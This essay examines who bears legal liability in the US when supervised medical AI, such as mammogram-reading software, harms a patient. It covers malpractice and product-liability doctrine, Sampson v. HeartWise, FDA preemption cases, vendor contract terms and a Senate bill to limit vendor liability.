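# Does a supervising clinician justify limits on vendor liability for medical AI?

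## Supervised medical AI and the basic rules of liability

Medical AI is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan or a health record, and returns a finding, a risk score or a recommendation. Most of it is meant to be used with a licensed clinician, who is expected to check the output before it affects the patient. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules for radiology products, notes that most computer-aided detection and diagnosis devices authorized by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, serve as decision support and not as primary diagnostic tools. Vendors, courts and legislators have treated the clinician's check as a reason to limit the vendor's liability when a patient is harmed.

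In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 58-year-old woman has a routine mammogram. An AI tool marks the scan normal, the radiologist agrees, and the clinic sends her home. Eighteen months later, another doctor finds a tumour where the old images show a faint shadow.

Several parties could have prevented this. The radiologist (the supervising clinician here) could have looked longer. The vendor (the company that develops or sells the system) could have trained it on more scans like hers, or set it to raise the alarm at a lower level of suspicion. The health system (the hospital, clinic or group that bought the tool and set the conditions of its use) could have tested it on its own patients first, or given the radiologist fewer scans to read in a morning. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes roughly this view in an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to all three, as Vaidya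 reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). The party with the best chance of preventing the harm may still end up paying nothing.

### What the supervising clinician sees, and when

"The radiologist agreed" can describe different events. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes second-reader use, in which the radiologist interprets the scan without help and only then sees the software's output. In that case, the radiologist in the example would have judged the faint shadow before learning that the tool had found nothing.

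*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening service in Aberdeen that went further. Human readers finished their usual double reading of scans from 10,889 women, and saw the AI output only when the tool had flagged a woman they had cleared. This happened 1,345 times. After a further human review, the service recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Under this arrangement, readers never see a false "normal" from the AI, so it cannot mislead them. The arrangement increased the reading workload by about 6%.

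In concurrent reading, the AI's output is available throughout, so the radiologist looks at the shadow while the screen shows a low score and no marks. This creates more opportunity for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes, two of which used concurrent reading. In both, the radiologist alone made the decision.

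Other programmes use the software to choose which scans a human reads. The FDA calls such products computer-triage devices, and gives the example of a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician needs to review them. In the screening studies of this approach, the software set aside between 20% and 70% of examinations. If the woman's clinic had worked this way, the "normal" mark would have taken her scan off the radiologist's list. The vendor could truthfully say that radiologists review the flagged cases, but that review would not have helped her. In a milder version, from a Swedish trial in the same review, someone reads every scan, but only the scans with the highest risk scores get a second reader. A patient whose scan is wrongly marked "normal" would then miss the second reading.

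Newer systems draft the decision and leave the clinician to approve it. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two devices that interpret chest X-rays and write the report a radiologist would normally write. (Breakthrough designation speeds up FDA review but does not permit sale.) One such product, Cognita CXR, generates preliminary findings that radiologists review and finalize, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures US FDA breakthrough device designation*. The radiologist's job shifts from searching an image towards editing a text, and if the draft omits a tumour, the text contains nothing about it to correct.

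Supervision can also come after the software has acted. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that US doctors use for billing, describes software that starts treatment or further tests automatically while a physician reviews its performance, typically over many interventions. Auditing a sample of past cases works the same way. An audit might protect future patients by revealing that the tool misses too many cancers in dense breast tissue, but it would probably come too late for the woman in the example. The appendix also has an intermediate level, where the software must give the clinician a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, and doing nothing counts as consent.

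Finally, a clinician may not review the case at all. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports some mammograms as normal without a radiologist, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). A system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician checking that case. The AMA uses the word more broadly, since its lowest "autonomous" level still requires a physician to accept or reject each recommendation.

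These differences matter because a common rule of thumb ignores most of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) puts liability on the developer when someone uses an autonomous tool correctly, and on the clinician when the tool is assistive, because clinicians are "fully capable of independent assessment". This factual claim is fairly plausible for a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the output, less so for one who edits a draft, and untrue for a scan that nobody opened. Even in the favourable arrangements, the claim depends on the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the supervising clinician corrects.

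### What the patient has to prove

US injury law is mostly state law. An injured patient has to show that each part of her claim is more likely true than not.

Her most familiar claim is malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, lists its four elements: the doctor owed the patient a duty, the doctor fell short of the profession's standard, this caused the injury, and a court can compensate the injury. Missing a cancer is not malpractice in itself, since careful radiologists miss some. The court compares the radiologist with a reasonable one of similar training, usually with the help of expert witnesses. It is unclear how much weight a reasonable radiologist would give to the tool's "normal" mark, and Schweikart expects the standard to stay uncertain while the technology is new. Radiologists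 cannot safely use reliance on the tool as an excuse, because they are generally responsible for their readings whether or not they use AI (*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, 2025). The woman must also show that finding the tumour earlier would have changed her outcome, which is hard to prove if the cancer grows fast.

The natural claim against the vendor is product liability, which is a seller's liability for harm from a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. A design defect affects every copy, and might occur if the vendor trained the tool on too few women with dense breasts. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the vendor's own design, such as a corrupted file in the copy this clinic installed. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk, such as a known weakness with one type of tumour.

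Proving any of these is difficult. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injury from software, medical and otherwise. Plaintiffs struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect, because they had to show how and why the software produced a wrong output, not only that it did. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable.

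Every detection tool misses some cancers, and how many depends on its threshold. The software in the Aberdeen study came with four settings that trade missed cancers against false alarms. A single miss therefore does not by itself show that a tool is badly designed, and the woman would need evidence of its performance over many patients. The vendor or the health system holds most of that evidence. A summary of US product law that Schweikart quotes sets an even stricter test for medical devices, under which a design is defective only if reasonable clinicians who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe the device for any class of patients. States differ on whether to follow it.

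Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The inference works best when one party had exclusive control over whatever caused the harm. Schweikart points out that many developers may have worked on one AI system. This makes exclusive control hard to show, and a supervising radiologist makes it harder.

All this assumes that the software is a product, which courts have been reluctant to accept because software is not tangible. The classification matters because the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it took every possible care. If the software is a service, the patient has to prove that the vendor owed her a duty and was careless. The difference is smaller in design and warning cases, where the tests for a defect are close to a standard of what a reasonable maker would have done. Supervision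 affects the classification because software that only advises a doctor is a bit like a textbook, and nobody sues a textbook's publisher under product law. Schweikart also records the reply that diagnostic software affects patients much more directly than a textbook does, because it makes recommendations about their own cases.

The health system can be liable in two ways. The first is vicarious liability, which makes it responsible for its employees' negligence at work. If the radiologist is an independent contractor, as many US hospital doctors are, the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as its own. The second is liability for its own negligence, such as choosing a tool without checking it or failing to install an update. Vicarious liability for the software is more doubtful because it depends on control. Schweikart argues that it becomes impossible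 if a court finds that the AI is fully autonomous, or that its designers control it and the hospital does not.

### Five ways to limit what the vendor owes

Even with good evidence of a defect, the woman may be unable to hold the vendor liable. There are five ways to limit a vendor's liability.

If a court finds that the vendor owed the patient no duty, her negligence claim fails, however poor the software was. Mello and Guha describe one such dismissal, in which the court relied on a licence that left the final decision to physicians and on the developer not being a "healthcare provider" under state law.

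Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker meets its duty to warn a patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who then becomes responsible for warning the patient. If Vara or any other vendor tells radiologists that its tool is poor at detecting a certain type of tumour, a patient cannot claim that the vendor failed to warn her. The doctrine developed around prescription drugs, and *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) identifies two reasons for it: the doctor can translate a general warning into advice for one patient, and makers had no practical way to warn patients directly. The paper argues that neither reason fits generative AI well. When a language model produces a fluent but fabricated chain of evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to notice. That objection is weaker for mammograms, because the radiologist has the same image that the software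 analysed. The doctrine also concerns only warnings, so it does not clearly answer a claim that the tool was badly designed.

Federal law can displace state injury claims, which is called preemption. Congress barred the states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices, and a verdict that a device was unsafe can count as such a requirement. Whether preemption applies depends on the type of FDA review the device went through.

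An indemnification clause, in which one party agrees to pay claims made against the other, can shift the cost of liability between vendor and hospital. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output, and hospitals for errors that come from poor deployment or misuse. A vendor with more bargaining power might instead get the hospital to pay for output errors. Such a clause does not by itself bind the patient, who never signed the contract. She can still sue the vendor, which can then seek reimbursement from the hospital. The clause protects the vendor only to the extent that the hospital can pay, which is one reason for contracts to require a minimum level of insurance. The contract's wording can still hurt the patient indirectly if a court treats a licence that gives the doctor the final decision as a sign that the vendor owed her no duty.

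Lastly, a legislature can pass a statute that grants immunity or caps damages. Immunity bars the patient's claim, while a cap lets her win but limits how much she can recover. She bears any loss above the cap unless another defendant or an insurer pays it.

Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall who studies malpractice litigation, told the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) that he suspects software companies will be "in a better position to immunize themselves from liability".

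### Three aims for any rule

Whether that would be bad depends on what liability is for. One aim is to prevent harm, which favours putting the cost on whoever can reduce the risk, so that they have a reason to do so. Another is to compensate the injured, for which fault matters less than whether somebody solvent pays without years of litigation. A third is to get useful systems to patients soon.

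These aims can conflict in the mammogram case. If the radiologist alone is liable, the woman may be compensated, since doctors usually carry insurance, but only if she can prove malpractice. That rule does little to prevent errors caused by training data that no radiologist could inspect. Making the vendor liable for every miss would give it a strong reason to improve the tool, but might also lead it to lower the threshold until the tool flags far too many healthy women, or to stay out of breast screening.

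Delay also harms patients, and they are harder to identify than the woman in the example. Mello and Guha warn that outsized fear of liability can slow adoption, and that not adopting a helpful tool could come to look harmful. Routine double reading had missed the 11 extra cancers found in Aberdeen, about one for every thousand women. It is less certain how much this finding shows about the harm of delay, because De Vries and colleagues did not yet have three years of follow-up, some of the authors worked for the tool's vendor, and the study cannot show how many of those 11 women would have come to harm without the software.

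## Who bears the loss now under court decisions, federal law and contracts

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states the health care provider is the liable party when a patient is harmed, whether or not AI played a part (Tanner, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, 2026). His view is an impression rather than a count of verdicts. The court decisions mostly fit it, though often for narrower reasons than people give.

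### Sampson v. HeartWise

The decided case most like the mammogram example is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (published by Justia), which the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on in May 2023.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because his father had died at 56 of a congenital heart defect and the family wanted to know who had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, which used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. The clinic's staff gave him the full set of up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Austin. Employees there entered them into software that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" according to set protocols, and no doctor at HeartWise looked at the results. As far as the opinion shows, the software was rule-based and did not use machine learning.

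The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. Jeffrey Saylor, one of the clinic's doctors, read the electrocardiogram himself, judged it normal, and reviewed the report. He testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, and that he did not think the images ever went to HeartWise. In September a nurse practitioner went over the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. On October 5 he collapsed at home and died. The autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition, had caused a fatal arrhythmia.

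His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. HeartWise answered that it had owed her husband no duty. Under its licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, whose results a doctor interprets.

The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise. Its opinion includes the two reasons that summaries such as Mello and Guha's usually give: the licence, and HeartWise not being a "healthcare provider" under state law. Other points in the opinion matter more for future patients.

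The court read the licence as making the doctors responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and deciding on referrals, and HeartWise responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software. It agreed that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. But Alicia Sampson had not accused HeartWise of that kind of mistake. In her complaint she alleged failures to diagnose, interpret and refer, and she had no evidence of a data-entry error or a faulty protocol. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed its program negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts did not support it. Her cardiologist testified that he was not criticizing HeartWise, and that the program suited people in their fifties and the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it.

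The claim against HeartWise also failed because of the kind of negligence the plaintiff alleged. She described bad medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise. The court concluded that HeartWise therefore could not be liable for it. A patient who complains that the software misdiagnosed her could fail for the same reason. She would have a better chance if she alleged that the vendor set the threshold wrongly and brought an expert who could show it.

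The court did, however, revive a fraud claim against HeartWise based on its website. Sampson's mother recalled that the family had probably read the site together before he booked, and the court thought a jury could find that he had relied on it. The court did not consider whether the advertising was false or caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. One justice dissented, noting that Sampson's intake form named his sister as the source and left the "internet" box unmarked.

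The court also reinstated the negligence claims against the doctors, but only because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. Mello and Guha describe the case as going to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinized an erroneous recommendation. The court did not decide whether the doctors should have done so. It also did not find that the recommendation was erroneous, because the plaintiff's expert on the standard of care never testified that the report should have flagged a problem.

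So the licence helped HeartWise mainly by settling which mistakes were its own, without making doctors responsible for a bad protocol. This is a reading of one state court's decision, and the court did not strictly need its remark about protocols to reach the result, so a court elsewhere could go further in the vendor's favour.

### The wider run of software cases

*Sampson* is one of the 51 decisions in Mello and Guha's review, few of which concerned AI specifically. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Examining the Liability Risk Surrounding Artificial Intelligence Tools in the Healthcare Environment* (2024), Mello and Guha collected judicial opinions in injury cases about AI and other software, and supplemented them with news, legal newsletters, scholarly articles and jury verdicts. Dinerstein's *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?* describes all 51 as having a "human in the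 loop", meaning that a person had some part in what the software did or led to.

The medical cases fall into three groups. The first concerns software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs said that a drug-management program's defective interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. The court let that claim proceed. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the complaint was that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because such software does administrative work, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence rather than malpractice.

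In other cases, as in *Sampson*, a clinician consults the software and then decides. Courts have disagreed about the vendor's liability in such cases. Some have allowed negligence claims against developers, but one court, in a case outside medicine, dismissed design claims because it did not regard an algorithm as a product and thought liability might infringe free speech.

The remaining group of cases involves software inside devices such as implants, monitors and surgical robots. In these cases, the people using the device may be at fault. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made an error when reprogramming an infusion pump, which then delivered a lethal dose of morphine.

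A human in the loop gives the patient two hard things to prove instead of one. She must explain how and why the software went wrong to recover from the vendor, and show that it was unreasonable to accept the output to recover from the doctor. The claim against the doctor is difficult when a tool works well on average but badly for patients like her, because she has to show that the doctor should have known about the weakness. If she fails to prove either claim, she may get no compensation for an injury caused by a software error.

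A claim can also fail on causation because it is unclear what the AI should be compared with. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello imagines a hospital that gives its nurses an AI alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had previously screened patients at the start of each shift with their own observation and a less accurate calculator. The alarm stays silent for a patient whose vital signs were unusual to begin with, and he dies. His family would have to show that he would have lived without the vendor's mistake, but if the comparison is the old calculator, it might have missed his sepsis too.

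These 51 decisions probably make patients' prospects look somewhat worse than they are, because defendants have more reason to settle strong claims, and a claim that settles early usually leaves no court opinion.

### Is AI a product?

Since that review, courts have further addressed whether software counts as a product, but mostly in cases about chatbots and social media.

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide after long use of a chatbot app. Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) says the order treats the app as a product if the defect is in its design rather than in the ideas it expresses. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the order left open whether the app is a product.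 The case settled before the court reached the merits.

If the distinction between design and ideas holds up, it should fit much of medical AI. A mammogram tool's threshold is a design choice in the ordinary sense. A drafted radiology report is less clear because its defect is a false sentence, though it would be strange to treat "no abnormality seen" as the expression of an idea.

Product liability claims over software have less support in California. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users, but the court would not extend product liability to the platforms. In consolidated California suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI calls it a "software based service". National Law Review points out that this description would decide whether product liability applies if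 the court accepted it.

The *K.G.M.* verdict also shows that a plaintiff who proves negligence can win even if the software isn't classified as a product. Mello told Stanford Medicine that courts are becoming more willing to classify software as a product as it becomes embedded in physical things, and that some case law already treats autonomous driving software as one. By that logic, AI inside a scanner or a surgical tool should qualify more easily than a program that a hospital reaches through a browser, even if the two do the same job. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, covers software as a product.

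### Suits over clinical AI

The best-known suits over AI used by clinicians concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that two patients sued in Texas after having strokes, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. One of them, Donna Fernihough, had a stroke in May 2023 after her carotid artery was damaged during surgery. Acclarent, one of the defendants, replied that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

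Fernihough's lawyers allege that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. If they can prove it, they will have a specific design decision of the kind that plaintiffs in the older cases could not find. They would still have to show that a wrong position on the screen led to the damage, and that the surgeon would not have caused the damage anyway.

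In another kind of case, no clinician stands between the software and the patient. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The plaintiff argues that the vendor acted as a health care provider, whereas HeartWise benefited from not being one.

### When federal law blocks the claim

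Federal law may preempt a patient's claim even if she can prove a defect. Under the 1976 statute on medical devices, courts first ask whether the FDA has set requirements specific to the device. If it has, they ask whether the patient's claim would impose a safety requirement "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's. The answer depends largely on how the device reached the market, and whether a clinician supervises the device does not affect it.

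The riskiest devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA reviews each device's design, labelling and manufacture. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The US Supreme Court held that premarket approval creates device-specific requirements, so federal law preempts state claims that the approved design or label was inadequate. Drug & Device Law, a blog by defence lawyers, has tallied 729 opinions on preemption for such devices and reports that the vast majority found preemption.

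A state-law claim can survive if the maker broke the federal rules, because state law then adds no requirement to the federal ones. In *Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, a case over an infant's hearing implant, the court dismissed the design, manufacturing and warning claims but kept three counts based on negligence, according to Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder*.

Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route under section 510(k) of the federal device law, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker wire, the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a 510(k) device because this review mainly tests equivalence, not safety. The Court noted that the FDA spent roughly 1,200 hours reviewing a device for premarket approval, but about 20 hours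 on a 510(k) submission.

The great majority of AI devices on the FDA's public list came through 510(k), and only a handful have premarket approval, so most claims over them are not preempted under *Lohr*. Mello and Guha's brief could mislead readers because it says that preemption protects certain devices that the FDA has "cleared". The FDA uses that word for devices that have passed 510(k) review, where preemption is usually weakest. A lot of medical AI has had no FDA review, partly because some decision-support software falls outside the FDA's device rules. Vendors of unreviewed software have no device-specific requirements on which to base a preemption defense.

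The unsettled part of the law concerns the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device that have no equivalent on the market but do not need premarket approval. The FDA admits such a device subject to "special controls", which are binding conditions on that type of product. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana considered whether these controls displace state claims.

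Katelyn Dickson, who has type 1 diabetes, used Dexcom's G6, a skin sensor that tracks blood glucose and warns of dangerous levels. She started using it while pregnant, on her doctor's advice, although the user guide told pregnant women not to use it. Dexcom paid the doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022. In October 2022, when Dickson was pregnant again, her glucose fell sharply and she crashed her car at 65 miles an hour. She alleged that the device had failed to alert her.

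In July 2024 the court held that the special controls met the first step of the test because they dictated how Dexcom had to validate the device and required its label to state how often alerts were correct, false or missed. Dickson claimed that the design and the label were inadequate, but not that Dexcom had broken these rules, so her claims would have added to the federal requirements. The court dismissed the design claim and gave her one chance to save the warning claim by citing newly acquired information about the risks.

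Dickson tried again and lost for good in September 2024. The second *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* ruling (2024) held that the rule letting makers strengthen a label on their own initiative covers drugs and premarket-approved devices, but not De Novo devices. The court also found her evidence too weak. Reported injuries had risen from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023, but the court wanted an analysis of causes, and the articles she cited gave none. The court noted that a federal court in California had ruled the same way in August in *Higginbottom v. Dexcom*.

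These trial-court rulings do not bind other courts, but their reasoning could extend well beyond De Novo devices. Once the FDA has created a category through De Novo review, later products can enter it through 510(k) and must meet the same special controls. The category for software that detects and diagnoses abnormalities on scans began with a De Novo device, and mammography tools now enter it through 510(k). The vendor in the mammogram example could therefore cite *Dickson*, and the woman could cite *Lohr*. Lower courts have disagreed on related arguments. In the first *Dickson* ruling, the court mentioned a Utah court that found preemption for contact lenses with a 510(k), and an Ohio court that rejected preemption in a case against DePuy Orthopaedics because the FDA documents there contained only suggestions.

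The Supreme Court strengthened preemption in June 2026 with *Monsanto v. Durnell*. The plaintiff argued that a pesticide should have carried a cancer warning, and the Court held that federal law barred the claim because the regulator had approved a label without one. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) stresses that the Court relied heavily on *Riegel* and rejected the argument that new evidence had made the approved label inadequate. Dickson had tried a similar argument. Reed Smith defends device makers and would like to use *Durnell* widely, but its *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption* concedes that applying the ruling to a 510(k) device would require a direct challenge to *Lohr*.

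Where preemption applies, it protects the maker of the device but not a doctor who recommends the device against its instructions, so the patient may be able to sue only those who provided the care.

### What vendors write into contracts

Vendors were using contracts to shift this risk long before modern AI. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Ross Koppel and David Kreda described agreements for electronic health records that left vendors practically free of liability, even when clinicians had followed the vendor's instructions. The vendors borrowed from the learned intermediary doctrine, arguing that they could not practise medicine and so clinicians should identify errors caused by faulty software.

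Today's contracts use several terms with overlapping effects, including disclaimers, which reject responsibility for a certain use or harm. Mello told Stanford Medicine in 2024 that OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT said nobody should use the model for medical decisions and that the company would not accept liability for injuries. Mello added that courts have historically not enforced product makers' disclaimers of liability for personal injury. Whether that history applies to medical AI depends partly on whether the software is a product.

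A liability cap limits what the vendor owes its customer, often to the previous year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a tool, and then pays $2 million to settle a claim over an error in its output. The vendor may have promised to indemnify the hospital for such claims, but if the cap covers the indemnity, the hospital gets $150,000 and bears the other $1.85 million. A hospital's lawyers would therefore want the indemnity excluded from the cap.

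Other clauses make the clinician responsible for verifying the output, or, like HeartWise's, leave the final decision to the clinic. A plaintiff can use a duty to verify as evidence against a radiologist who approved a scan too quickly. The duty can also allow the vendor to refuse to indemnify the hospital, if the vendor promised to pay only when customers used the tool as instructed. Almost any error that reaches a patient has got past someone who was supposed to verify the output, so a vendor whose contract has both terms can nearly always argue that the customer broke the instructions. The American Medical Association objects to indemnification clauses that leave doctors paying for the vendor's errors.

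Vendors sometimes also have a contract with the patient. Dexcom's phone app required users to accept terms that sent disputes to private arbitration, and Dexcom tried to hold Dickson to them. The court refused because the consent screen mentioned only websites, apps and software, and the glucose monitor worked without the app. The court might have enforced the terms if the screen had been better drafted.

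The terms a vendor can impose depend on who needs the deal more. In early 2024 Mello and Guha saw a buyer's market, with many developers competing for hospital contracts and patient data. Mello advises hospitals to use this leverage to obtain indemnification, proof of adequate insurance, and agreement that the disclaimers in the vendor's standard terms will not apply. That advice may work less well with the companies that make the most advanced general models. Tanner reports that in 2026 Anderson described "a standoff" between health systems and those companies over who will be responsible for AI agents. However, Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson takes this as a hint that more technology companies will accept a share of liability.

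### What an injured patient can expect

The woman with the missed tumour would probably first sue the radiologist, who is likely to have insurance, and the health system if it employs the radiologist. Her chances depend on what a competent radiologist would have done with the "normal" mark. Courts traditionally judged doctors by customary practice, which would help the radiologist if most colleagues approved such scans at a glance. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law often influence judges, adopted a test based on competence. According to Mello's slides, it is no defence under this test that many other providers give equally deficient care. Each state will decide whether to follow it.

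If she wins, she can recover her medical costs, lost earnings and damages for pain and suffering, though many states cap pain and suffering damages in malpractice cases. Those caps usually protect health care providers but not software companies, which is one reason she would want the vendor in the case even if the radiologist has good insurance. If she had died in Alabama, state law would allow only punitive damages for wrongful death.

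A patient who cannot sue the vendor may also recover less money. Suppose her losses are $1 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the radiologist and 40% to the vendor. Some states would let her collect the full $1 million from the radiologist. In others, each party pays only its own share, and some of these states let a jury assign fault to a party the patient cannot sue. If preemption bars her claim against the vendor in one of those states, she receives $600,000 and bears the remaining $400,000 herself.

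Her claim against the vendor is strongest if the tool has a 510(k) clearance or no FDA review, if she can get its performance data, and if an expert can identify a specific fault, such as a badly chosen threshold. Misleading advertising might give her another basis for a claim, as it did for Alicia Sampson, but most patients never see a vendor's advertising for a mammogram tool. None of the clinical rulings described above ordered a vendor to pay a patient.

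Most patients will never get a ruling. Mello notes that few negligent injuries become claims, and that lawyers are influenced by the severity of the harm and the ease of proof when deciding whether to take a case. US injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and pay for experts in advance, and a case about software needs experts on both the medicine and the code. A patient whose cancer became incurable during the 18-month delay might find a lawyer willing to take on that expense. If the delay meant that she needed harsher chemotherapy but recovered, she would more likely bear the loss herself, with her health insurer paying for the extra treatment.

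## The case for limiting vendor liability when a professional supervises

Patients already find it hard to recover money from a vendor, but in June 2025 Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced a bill to give more protection to AI developers whose customers are licensed professionals. Her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), argues that current rules put developers at legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Under the bill, doctors would still have to verify the AI's output and would be "ultimately responsible" for what they decide. The announcement is brief, but judges, defence lawyers and legal scholars have given reasons for most steps of its argument.

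### Why the clinician should answer for the decision

The argument starts from what each party knows and can do. The vendor's software receives a patient's mammogram, but the vendor never meets her and cannot order tests. The radiologist may also have her earlier scans and family history, can order an ultrasound if something looks odd, and can reject the software's answer. The radiologist also holds a licence that the state can revoke and usually carries malpractice insurance.

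The clinician is also the last person able to prevent the harm, because a wrong output does nothing until someone acts on it. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take Paxlovid, a Covid drug, with verapamil, a heart drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would recognize the danger. If so, a supervising doctor could stop this error in seconds, while the vendor would have to find it in advance among a vast number of drug pairs. Holding the doctor responsible places liability on the person who can most easily prevent the harm.

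That works for Paxlovid because the error is obvious to a trained person. With the faint shadow on the mammogram, the last person to look may not be the one who can prevent the harm most easily. The vendor might fix a weakness by retraining its tool once, when thousands of radiologists would otherwise have to catch the resulting errors one scan at a time. American courts once had a rule called "last clear chance", which let a careless plaintiff recover in full from a defendant who had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. Most states dropped it when they began to divide damages according to fault.

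Supporters of a limit also point out that the vendor does not control how customers use its product. It may sell the same tool to a clinic where radiologists have ten minutes for a difficult scan and to one where they have thirty seconds. In *Sampson*, the plaintiff's own expert faulted the clinic, not HeartWise, for screening such a young man. The law already gives manufacturers some protection. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare’s Black-Box AI Era*, explain that a manufacturer may escape liability if the user ignored its instructions or altered the product after the sale. The misuse defence fails if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Vendors can easily foresee that a busy radiologist might trust a "normal" mark too much, so they need more than this defence for reliable protection.

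The best economic argument for a limit is probably that full liability may keep vendors from offering tools that would help patients on balance. A patient cannot collect twice for one injury, but if the vendor and the doctor can each be liable for all of it, both have to insure against the whole loss and pay lawyers. If a tool reads 100,000 mammograms a year at $10 each, a single $1 million judgment would consume the year's revenue. The vendor could double its price or leave breast screening. Most of the benefit of finding a cancer early goes to the patient and her health insurer, while the vendor gets only its $10 and can be made to pay for all of the harm when a reading is wrong.

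Courts have accepted similar reasoning for other medical products. Duffourc and Gerke describe a defence for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which spares the maker strict liability for a design if the best available testing could not have made the product safe and its benefits justified the risk. California courts applied this defence to drugs, and later to devices, because they feared that liability would stifle medical research. AI might qualify too. But the defence depends on facts about the product, whereas a limit based on supervision would protect a product because of who uses it.

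It is unclear how often liability keeps useful tools off the market. Neither Lummis's announcement nor the findings in her bill name a product that liability has delayed. In *Shifting Liability* (2020), the law firm Crowell & Moring told device makers that there had been no significant product litigation over AI used as a physician's tool. Fear of lawsuits can deter investors before anybody sues, so the lack of cases does not refute Lummis's argument, but she has offered little evidence for it.

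### What the learned intermediary doctrine was for

In drug cases, courts have relied on the doctor in this way for decades. A seller must ordinarily warn foreseeable users of a dangerous product, but the learned intermediary doctrine lets a prescription drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient. Reed Smith's 50-state survey quotes Alabama judges who called this an "understandable exception". Every state has adopted the doctrine in some form, according to a 2022 Washington Supreme Court decision that Duffourc and Gerke cite.

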